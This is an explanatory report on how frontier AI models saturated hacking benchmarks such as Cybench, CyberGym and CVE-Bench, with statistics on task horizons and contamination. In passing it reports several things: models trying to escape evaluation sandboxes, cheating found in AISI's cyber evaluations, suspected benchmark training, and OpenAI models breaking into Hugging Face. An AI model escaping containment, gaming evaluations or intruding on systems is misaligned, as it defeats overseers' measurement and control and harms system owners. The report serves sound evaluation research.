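# How frontier AI models outgrew the tests of their hacking ability, and the US testing deadline of 1 August 2026

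## What the July 2026 report said and how a hacking benchmark works

On 7 July 2026 the US news outlet Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that frontier AI models, the most capable general models at a given time, had become too good at hacking for the benchmarks that measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Axios warned that without better benchmarks, policymakers and corporate security teams have no clear way to predict what a new model can do or whether its developer can safely release it. US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up their own classified benchmarking process.

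According to Axios, the older benchmarks consist of isolated tasks. A model solves a predictable, staged hacking challenge, or it rediscovers a software flaw that maintainers have already fixed and that was not in the model's training data. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can plan over many steps and use software tools on their own, and scores on isolated tasks give little idea of what they could do in practice.

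Axios supported the claim with a warning from Stanford University that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The quotation is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, and refers to AI tests in general. Its accompanying example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark meant to be hard for AI, on which frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year. Hacking tests also fit this pattern. Among the benchmarks for AI agents in the same chapter, scores rose most steeply on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles.

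Several organisations had already begun building replacements. Axios named the security company Wiz, the evaluation company Vals AI, and Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with OpenAI and Anthropic and released a benchmark on real systems in June. These projects differ in what they test. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* presents 257 challenges in five areas, from finding unknown flaws to cloud security. Vals AI's CyberBench has models reproduce and repair crashes in open-source projects. It mostly leaves out network intrusion and web applications, so it is more like the older tests than a simulated attack. Axios also mentioned a "standardized benchmark" that Anthropic was preparing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it a framework, and it would score the severity of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's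 safeguards) rather than a model's hacking skill.

The article's harshest criticism of the benchmarks came from David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin. He said that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by the last quarter of 2025 the firm had concluded that those benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". He thinks they test "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". He wants tests of longer and more sophisticated attacks, in environments like real production systems, with a record of how much effort or money each attack takes. He also said that testing is harder because models increasingly try to escape the closed environments in which evaluators run them.

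Slater has a commercial interest in the answer. Armadin sells AI red teaming, which means it uses AI agents to attack customers' systems, with their permission, to find weak points before real attackers do. It gains if buyers believe that AI attackers are strong and that public tests cannot measure them. It launched with $189.9 million from investors, according to SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia's Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding*. The four-week figure is hard to check because Axios published neither the scores nor the names of the benchmarks. Armadin had also given its agents additional training and help from human experts, so the result describes a specialised product, not a frontier model as its developer releases it.

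Others in the industry reached a similar view, though. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a follow-up published on 24 July, Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, said, "There is a crisis in benchmarking." Cisco had just built an internal benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Karbasi added that if everyone gets 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

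### Flaws, exploits and three kinds of test

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what they are not permitted to do. An exploit is a working way to use that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about and so have no fix for.

Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate skills. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which announced the June benchmark, gives some reasons a discovered flaw may not lead to an attack: the faulty code may not run in the software as its owner has set it up, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. When Anthropic ran its models on a benchmark of known flaws, all the models could trigger the flaws, but only some got further. A benchmark therefore has to specify which skill it measures. *ExploitGym*, for instance, gives the model the vulnerable code and an input that triggers the flaw, and the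 model has to turn that input into a working exploit.

Most of the established hacking tests take one of three forms. The first is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), in which the model must solve a self-contained security puzzle to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Scoring needs no judgement because the model either produces the string or does not. CTFs are also easy to repeat and to sort by difficulty. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has CTFs ranging from non-expert to expert level. AISI acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even the expert puzzles test specific skills in isolation. A real attack, by contrast, may chain dozens of steps across many machines.

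Known-flaw tests use real software instead of puzzles. Evaluators give the model an old version of a program with a vulnerability that its maintainers have since fixed, and the model has to reproduce, exploit or repair the flaw. This is closer to the daily work of security staff. But descriptions of the flaw, and often the fix itself, are public, so the model may have been trained on them. Irregular calls this known-solution contamination. A model can therefore succeed through a mix of reasoning and recall, and the score does not show how much of each it used.

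A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must complete a long chain of attack steps. Experts build AISI's ranges, and each chain starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. Evaluators can record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it reaches the end, so a range still provides information when no model finishes.

### How a success rate comes about

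A benchmark's main result is usually a success rate, the share of attempts or of tasks that a model completes. The choice between the two matters a good deal. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 30% of its attempts. The leaderboard in Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* ranks agents by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which here is 30%. It also offers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.3)^k, or 83% for five attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

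The second setting that affects every score is the token budget, which caps how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a model may read and write in one attempt. Evaluators cap tokens to keep tests affordable, and until late 2025 this made little difference because most models got stuck long before they reached the cap. But in March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

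Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase is a little over four and a half doublings, so each would add between five and six points. Gaining the next five or six points would require one more doubling, or another 50 million tokens per attempt.

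AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, varied the token budget on several benchmarks and found that tasks that would take a skilled human longer also need more tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that would distinguish strong models from each other. If a model's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the reported score is a lower bound on its ability. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a low cap understates the difference between them.

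Two scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same budget and counted attempts the same way. Outside testers often cannot use a large budget. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and researchers often have to share one connection with a usage limit.

### When a benchmark is full

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its attainable maximum that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that they score near the ceiling. If the top models bunch together lower down, the paper calls it stagnation. Wiz's leaderboard has shown something similar. Its two leading agents scored 77.2% and 77.0%, so the test cannot rank them even though it is not saturated.

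A difference of a few points near the top of a benchmark means little, because luck alone can produce it. Cybench has 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points. A model that would solve 95% of an endless supply of similar tasks will do a little better or worse on any particular 40. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. With s = 0.95 and n = 40, it is about 3.4 points. This model would solve 37 tasks or fewer about one time in three, and 39 or 40 about two times in five.

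Suppose one model scores 93% and another 97% on the 40 tasks. The gap is four points, or less than two tasks, and its standard error is about 4.9 points. By the common 95% convention, a gap counts as real only if it is nearly twice its standard error, which is about 9.5 points here, so these scores don't show that the second model is better. The benchmark would need around 230 tasks for a four-point gap to meet that standard. Running the same 40 tasks repeatedly helps only in part, because it averages out the luck of single attempts but the tasks remain a small sample of what a hacker might have to do.

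Akhtar and colleagues turned this reasoning into a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model's scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index runs from 0 to 1, and they count saturation as high from 0.7 upwards. Of 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 reached that level.

That count depends on how the index treats test size. By default, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. A 40-task test with its best model at 97% and its fifth at 93% then gets an index of about 0.90. Using the actual number of tasks, as in the calculation above, gives 0.51, which is only moderate. When they switched methods, just 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although most moved only to a neighbouring one and the ranking barely changed.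 The exact figure of 29 is therefore less certain than the finding that many tests are full.

The study also casts doubt on keeping test questions secret as a remedy. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones, though only four benchmarks in the sample had secret questions. Larger benchmarks were less saturated than smaller ones.

The highest achievable score may be below 100% because some tasks are faulty. The instructions may omit something essential, the software may not run as intended, or the scoring program may reject a correct solution. If two of 40 tasks cannot be passed for these reasons, the highest achievable score is 95%, and a model that reaches it has no room to improve, although it appears to have five points left to gain. A score above that maximum would be a worse sign, since it would suggest that the model had access to the expected answer in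 advance or got credit without solving the task as intended.

Such faults are common in AI tests. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found invalid question rates from 2% to 42%. The chart of those figures labels them "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 most suspect questions, so the rate across a whole test may well be lower. Akhtar and colleagues give a coding example, SWE-bench Verified, which is a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had scoring tests that rejected working solutions, so a plateau in scores partly reflected faults in the benchmark.

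A saturated benchmark can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, as Irregular observes. It can also be used to compare smaller models or to notice when a new version has got worse. But it can no longer measure the upper end of the strongest models' skill, which a government needs to know if it wants to set a threshold within that range.

### Full tests and defended systems

A saturated test does not show whether the top-scoring models can break into a well-defended system. In a CTF, no one is defending the target. AISI's ranges are far more realistic, but they also had no active defenders or defensive tools when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one from start to finish, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them,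 but would not say for sure that it could attack well-defended ones. The research organisation RAND reached a similar view of the tests in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, and recommends testing in environments with active defenders.

Slater told Axios that the public benchmarks were saturated. Whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment is a separate question, and he said the field is "very far away" from measuring that.

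Weak tests can understate a model's hacking ability as well as overstate it. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, the security company Gray Swan describes entering an AI agent in a trial against human professionals on a large university's live network. The agent placed second overall and outperformed 90% of the human participants. Gray Swan argues that benchmarks had missed this ability partly because the software evaluators usually use to run models is too weak to bring out what they can do.

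Two weeks after the Axios report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) considers the incident in line with what experts and existing benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect. The break-in shows more directly than any benchmark score could that models can break into real systems, at least for one company on one occasion. It is of little help in ranking models, since nobody can repeat the same incident with a different one.

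## Cybench and CyberGym: public tests that filled up first

Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and CyberGym, a collection of old flaws in real software, are two of the best-known public hacking benchmarks. Developers report scores on them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The best models scored about 18% on each test at its launch. The top score passed 90% on Cybench within eighteen months and 80% on CyberGym within ten.

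### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form) and a miscellaneous category. *Cybench* measures each task's difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve it in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The researchers automatically run a solution script for every task to confirm that the task can still be solved, so broken tasks should be rare.

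The model works in a Linux environment with standard security tools. It issues a command, reads the output and continues until it submits the flag or runs out of turns. The main score is the share of tasks it solves without hints. Many tasks were beyond the models of the time, so a plain success rate would have shown little. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divided the tasks into smaller questions leading to the flag. The best of the eight models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%. GPT-4o solved 5. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The researchers intended Cybench to "remain relevant for years to come".

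Scores rose slowly at first. Princeton's HAL leaderboard, which uses its own runs of the test, had o3-mini in first place at 25% in early 2025, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet only matched the launch record. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks tests relevant to AI takeover scenarios, lists much higher scores for models released later that year. The 2026 scores come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

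| Date | Model | Cybench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 25% | Princeton HAL |
| May 2025 (release) | Claude Opus 4 | 38% | TakeOverBench |
| September 2025 (release) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | TakeOverBench |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% (37 tasks) | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% (35 tasks) | Anthropic |

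The test conditions changed over time. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 15 turns and let it read 6,000 tokens at a time, while AISI now uses budgets of tens of millions of tokens. Anthropic left out a few tasks that it had trouble running. Sonnet 4.5's scores give some idea of how much such differences matter, since TakeOverBench lists it at 55% and Anthropic's February card at 60%. That five-point gap is not negligible, but it is small compared with the overall rise of more than 80 points.

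Anthropic considered Cybench saturated by February 2026. Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the tasks on a single attempt and all of them with 30 attempts. In April, Mythos Preview solved every task on all ten attempts, and Anthropic described the benchmark as "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The company was also considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results. Mythos Preview would still have scored 87.5% if it had failed all five of the tasks that Anthropic left out.

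The April card also revised the scores of older models, because Anthropic had found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. A web transcription of the card's chart, also titled *Cybench*, gives the new scores as 89% for Opus 4.5, up from 79% in February, and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had dropped two more tasks since February, but even if Opus 4.5 had failed both every time, leaving them out would have raised its score only to about 84%. Grading errors therefore accounted for part of the gap between the models' February scores and a perfect score.

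After the correction, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were tied at 100%. On CyberGym, the same card put them 16 points apart.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs large numbers of random inputs to find ones that make them crash. All are memory-safety errors, mostly in C or C++ programs. The researchers chose this type of error because it is common and dangerous, and because existing tools detect it reliably by stopping the program with an error report. CyberGym tests nothing else, so a model's score does not directly measure its skill with web applications, logic errors or weak cryptography.

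In the standard version of the task, the model receives the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw. The median description has 24 words, and the median project has about 387,000 lines of code. The model must produce an input that triggers the described flaw, but it doesn't have to build a working exploit. The scoring program runs the input on the vulnerable and patched versions of the software, and the model succeeds only if the vulnerable version crashes and the patched one does not. If both crash, the model has hit a different flaw.

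The benchmark has four levels of difficulty. At level 0, the model gets no description of the flaw. Level 1, the standard task, adds a description of a couple of dozen words. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashes, and level 3 adds the fix itself. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws at level 1 and only 3.5% at level 0, so the short description more than doubled its success rate.

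The highest score on the full set at launch was 17.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 later scored 22.0% on a random subset of 300 tasks with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Low scores and many tasks made CyberGym an obvious next step after Cybench, and the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM adopted it for their system cards.

Three sources extend the series into the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects results from many hacking tests. *GPT-5.5-Cyber vs Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post by the software company Lushbinary, is a weaker source. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reviews the state of the leaderboard.

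| Date | Model | CyberGym score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Lushbinary |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | Lushbinary |
| Later in 2026 | Several companies' systems | Over 90% (claimed) | depthfirst |

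CyberGym's 1,507 tasks reduce the role of luck. At a score of 83%, the standard error is about one point, compared with more than three for a strong model on Cybench. Even so, GPT-5.5-Cyber's 1.8-point lead over Mythos 5 is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level, which would require a gap of about 2.6 points if the two runs are treated as independent. Revisions to a single model's score can be larger than that. Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview gives Opus 4.6 a score of 67%, while Epoch AI uses 74%, following a note in Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.7.

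### How high a CyberGym score can go

Epoch AI concluded on 11 June 2026 that Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" both benchmarks. The model scored 100% on Cybench and 83% on CyberGym. Whether 83% counts as saturation depends on the highest score attainable on CyberGym.

Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, or some 75, have descriptions too vague to identify the intended flaw reliably. A project with hundreds of thousands of lines of code may contain several flaws that match a vague description, and a model that triggers the wrong one fails. Even a highly skilled model might sometimes pick the right one, but not reliably. Epoch AI therefore treats 95% as the maximum score when it combines CyberGym with other tests in its index of hacking ability. On that scale, Mythos Preview's 83% becomes about 87%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% becomes about 90%.

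Wang and colleagues had published a similar figure. They used GPT-4.1 to filter out flaws with uninformative descriptions, then had people check 300 cases, and found the filter to be 96% precise. If the other 4% are vague descriptions that slipped through, the full benchmark would contain about 60 of them. With a sample of 300, 4% is consistent with Epoch AI's 5%.

If the maximum score were 95%, Mythos Preview would still be about 180 tasks short of it, so the test would not yet be full. Epoch AI suspects the true maximum is lower. The instructions do not make it very clear that the model must use only the described flaw. Anthropic has reported that frontier models make the target program crash more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures may therefore come from models that found a real flaw but not the one the scoring program was checking for.

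The later claims of more than 90% complicate this. If they are right, the maximum cannot be much below 90%, and Mythos Preview could have solved about 100 more tasks. But the extra points may not reflect hacking skill. depthfirst examined failed attempts and found that some were caused by limits of the test software, mismatched crash records, or descriptions that disagreed with the fix. It argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect how well a company has tuned its system to CyberGym. This is plausible, though depthfirst has built its own internal benchmark and has some interest in seeing CyberGym retired.

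Developers were slower to give up CyberGym than Cybench. In the same April card where it dismissed Cybench, Anthropic considered CyberGym a better measure of what a model can do. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5-Cyber with its CyberGym score eleven days after Epoch AI's article. The summary of a later Anthropic system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists four cyber evaluations as examples. Neither Cybench nor CyberGym is among them, though Anthropic may still have run both.

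Much of the group behind CyberGym has since built a broader test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects, and the model must discover each flaw, reproduce it and write a fix. Scores on a related test, Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which covers finding and patching bugs, have already bunched together. On 5 November 2026, a system called Wonder led its leaderboard with 80.4%, and the next eight systems scored between 74.6% and 78.0%. MiMo V2.6 Flash, at five cents per test, came within three points of Gemini 4 Argon, which cost about a hundred times as much.

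### Training on the test

High scores could also come from contamination, if the models saw the tasks or their published solutions in training. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from another set of puzzles, from a New York University competition. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The two years may have differed in difficulty, but one would expect this pattern from a model that had learned published solutions.

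Cybench relied mainly on recent tasks to limit the chance that models had seen them in training. Nearly half the tasks appeared after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of the tested models ended. Zhang and colleagues found that almost all of those models' successes were on tasks too new for them to have seen. The remaining model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the highest score, but its training data ran to April 2024, and the researchers could not tell how much this had helped it.

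This protection wears off as models are trained on newer data. The competitions published their tasks with detailed solutions, and Zhang and colleagues say on Cybench's website that they released their code and full details of their test runs. Training data that includes web pages from 2025 or later could contain all of this material. Nobody can repeat the original check on a model trained on such data, because none of the 40 tasks is newer than the data. Mythos Preview's perfect score could therefore reflect great skill, some recall, or both.

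For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues ran a more formal test. They compared each model's success rates on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended.

| Model | Flaws disclosed before the cutoff | Flaws disclosed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. This is evidence against a large effect from contamination, but the test was not very sensitive. GPT-4.1 was tested on only 142 newer flaws and solved 8. With so few cases, its success rate would have had to fall by about five percentage points, or roughly half, for the drop to be statistically significant. It fell by 4.1 points, so contamination could have contributed a good deal to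 GPT-4.1's score without being detected.

Wang and colleagues also argued that reproducing a flaw takes long chains of reasoning that can't be copied from the internet, and that the low scores confirmed this. Scores are now above 80%, so they no longer support that argument. The benchmark's data all come from public repositories, and its newest flaw dates from April 2025, so again there are no flaws newer than the latest models' training data to use for comparison.

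The best evidence that the skill is real is that models have also found flaws nobody had reported, which they cannot have memorised. During their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 9 such zero-days that the models had triggered by accident while trying to reproduce other flaws. They then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current versions of 431 projects and confirmed 25 more. GPT-5 found 22 of these and GPT-4.1 found 7, with some overlap. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 also beat GPT-4.1 on the benchmark. Frontier models' failures are further evidence of skill, because they often seem to crash the program through a different flaw from the intended one, whereas a model recalling a stored answer would probably trigger the right one.

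Amin Karbasi of Cisco was describing something more deliberate when he spoke to Axios about companies training on the benchmark, though he named no company or test. On CyberGym, a cluster of scores near 95% would be weak evidence of such training, because systems without it would also cluster there if 95% is the highest achievable score. A company can also raise its score without changing the model's training, by adapting the software around the model to the quirks of the scoring program. Testing on new flaws would help separate these explanations, because memorised answers would be useless, while a system tuned to the scoring program would keep its advantage if the format stayed the same.

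### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on web applications, which CyberGym leaves out. It contains 40 applications with critical vulnerabilities published in May and June 2024. The model succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, such as reading protected data or logging in as an administrator. In one version it receives a description of the flaw, and in the other it has to find the flaw itself. The best system at launch succeeded on 13% of the tasks when it had the description and five attempts.

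OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 applications and, according to Epoch AI, gives the model neither a description nor the source code. *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects published results for this harder version. The original researchers measured 8% in March 2025, and OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. With 34 tasks, the standard error at 90% is about five points, so the test could hardly rank two models that both score near 90%.

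The 90% also comes from version 1.0 of the benchmark. A later audit found problems with how that version judged success, which the developers corrected in version 2.0. In January 2026 they also replaced one of the eight goals. OpenAI's score is therefore not directly comparable with results from the current version. Steel.dev notes in its directory of agent benchmarks that CVE-Bench's developers keep their reference exploits private to limit contamination. This can protect only some of the tasks, because Zhu and colleagues based their exploits on published ones wherever these existed.

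## Task-length estimates from AISI and Lyptus Research

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Unlike a percentage score, it has no fixed maximum. METR, a research non-profit, proposed it for software engineering in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and AISI and Lyptus Research, an Australian group, have since applied it to hacking. On AISI's tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Two models released in April then solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could not estimate those models' horizons with any precision.

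### From success rates to a time horizon

Evaluators first establish how long each task takes a person. METR times skilled people who know the field but have no background on the particular task. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The evaluators then run each model on all the tasks and record how often it succeeds.

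Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR's method describes this decline with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. It can be written so that the chance of success on a task of human length T is

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h50)^b)

where h50 is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and b sets how steeply success falls off. Evaluators look for the values of h50 and b that best match the model's results, then read off the task length at the success rate they care about. At 80%, that length is h50 × (1/4)^(1/b). With b = 1, a model that has a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. Horizons at different success rates are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

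AISI's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes refer to how long the tasks take people, and the model may take more or less time. The figure is an average and applies only to tasks similar to AISI's. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, while they easily complete others that people find hard.

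The last step is to plot the horizons of successive best models against time and fit an exponential curve:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

In this formula h0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives a horizon of about 94 minutes after a year. A doubling time of 8 months gives about 45 minutes. After two years the figures are just over nine hours and just over two hours, so a modest disagreement about d soon becomes a large disagreement about what models can do. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time, so the curve for the best models starts somewhat higher.)

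Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizon itself. If people need half as long for every task as the evaluators think, all the horizons halve, but the doubling time d stays the same. Errors that grow with task length distort the doubling time more. If the times are right for short tasks but twice too high for long ones, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does as models move from short tasks to long ones. AISI has only a few human timings for its longest tasks, where such an error would matter most.

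### AISI's estimates

AISI bases its horizons on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to identify and exploit weaknesses in a target system. The suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. They cover areas such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Their four difficulty levels range from tasks for people with a technical background but little security knowledge to tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks for comparisons with older models, and only eight of those are at the top level. It does not use its cyber ranges to calculate horizons, because it had only two in May.

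AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the first public estimate in December 2025. At a 50% success rate, the horizon was under ten minutes at the start of 2023 and had passed one hour by the middle of 2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so the horizon could have been growing faster. Experts estimated all the human task times used in the calculation.

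In February 2026 AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% success. This estimate covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem step by step before they answer). AISI describes the change as an acceleration. The switch from 50% to 80% success cannot explain the shorter doubling time, because the November estimate was eight months at both levels. But the December chart went back to early 2023, before reasoning models existed, and a curve fitted to a slow period and a fast one will have a slope between the two. Progress may therefore have sped up by less over those three months than the estimate fell, which was over 40%.

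With so few models, the trend could easily depend on one of them. AISI checked this by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is fairly narrow, but it still corresponds to anything from a 5.3-fold to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon over a year. AISI used the same tasks in every version of the calculation, so the check doesn't show whether the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

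METR's software tasks provide better support. AISI used METR's published horizons to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for the best models since late 2024, also at 80% success. Software engineering is a broader skill than hacking, and METR built and timed its tasks separately, so a quirk in AISI's suite is unlikely to explain the fast growth. But the two results are not fully independent, because both organisations test many of the same models and use the same method. Any fault in the method would affect both results.

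Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both of AISI's trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Including Mythos Preview in METR's data barely changes the software trend, which goes from 4.2 months to 4.0. Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

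### How the tasks ran out

AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time after AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

The method estimates a horizon from the task length at which a model begins to fail, so it cannot estimate the horizon precisely when a model solves even the longest tasks every time. A curve that starts to fall at two days then fits the results almost as well as one that starts to fall at two weeks, which is why the upper ends of AISI's uncertainty ranges for the two models are so high. Any horizon above 12 hours is an extrapolation, and AISI acknowledges that it has no tasks long enough to show how quickly the models' reliability would drop.

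Six tasks are also a small sample for establishing a minimum. If a model could always solve 80% of tasks of eight hours or more and never solve the others, it would have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of getting six tasks that it could solve. Repeated attempts at the same six would not help, because the model would solve them every time. AISI would need 14 such tasks, all solved, to bring this chance below 5%. The models' results on shorter tasks add some information, but AISI warns that a larger sample of long tasks could move the estimate in either direction.

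At the old trend's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours would take about five and a half doublings, or 26 months. Mythos Preview was solving all the longest tasks by May 2026, about eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5. Some of that gap comes from starting the curve at Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best model of its time, and perfect results on six tasks do not prove that the 80% horizon has reached 12 hours. But both errors would have to be large to bring Mythos Preview back to the trend line.

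AISI could still draw its chart only because it had made the test artificially hard by limiting tokens. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate horizons. AISI also runs the models in a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps), which lowers their scores further. The token limit is low by AISI's own standards, since it gives models up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and thinks recent models would probably improve with even more.

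A fixed token limit lets AISI compare models from different years under the same conditions. However, AISI found in its study of larger token budgets that the limit affects how fast the frontier appears to move, as well as how capable each model looks. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit holds them back most and makes the doubling time look longer than it would with a generous budget.

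The measured horizon could also err in the other direction and be too long. On 21 July AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the scoring might count a cheat as a success. There are so few long tasks that a few such cases among them would matter.

The narrow suite still works for models below the frontier. In July AISI used the 70-task subset, with five attempts per task and the same token limit, to measure how far open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The closest matches were the same when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. AISI cautions that these results do not predict how soon open-weight models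 will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

AISI announced no newer doubling time in the posts it listed up to 26 October 2026. In May, it said it was building new ranges, improving the old ones and adding active defences.

### Lyptus Research and its forerunners

Lyptus's estimates began with a July 2025 research note by its founder, Sean Peters, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five public hacking benchmarks, with tasks that would take a human expert anywhere from half a second to 25 hours. Peters found that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months and was only six minutes for the best models of the time.

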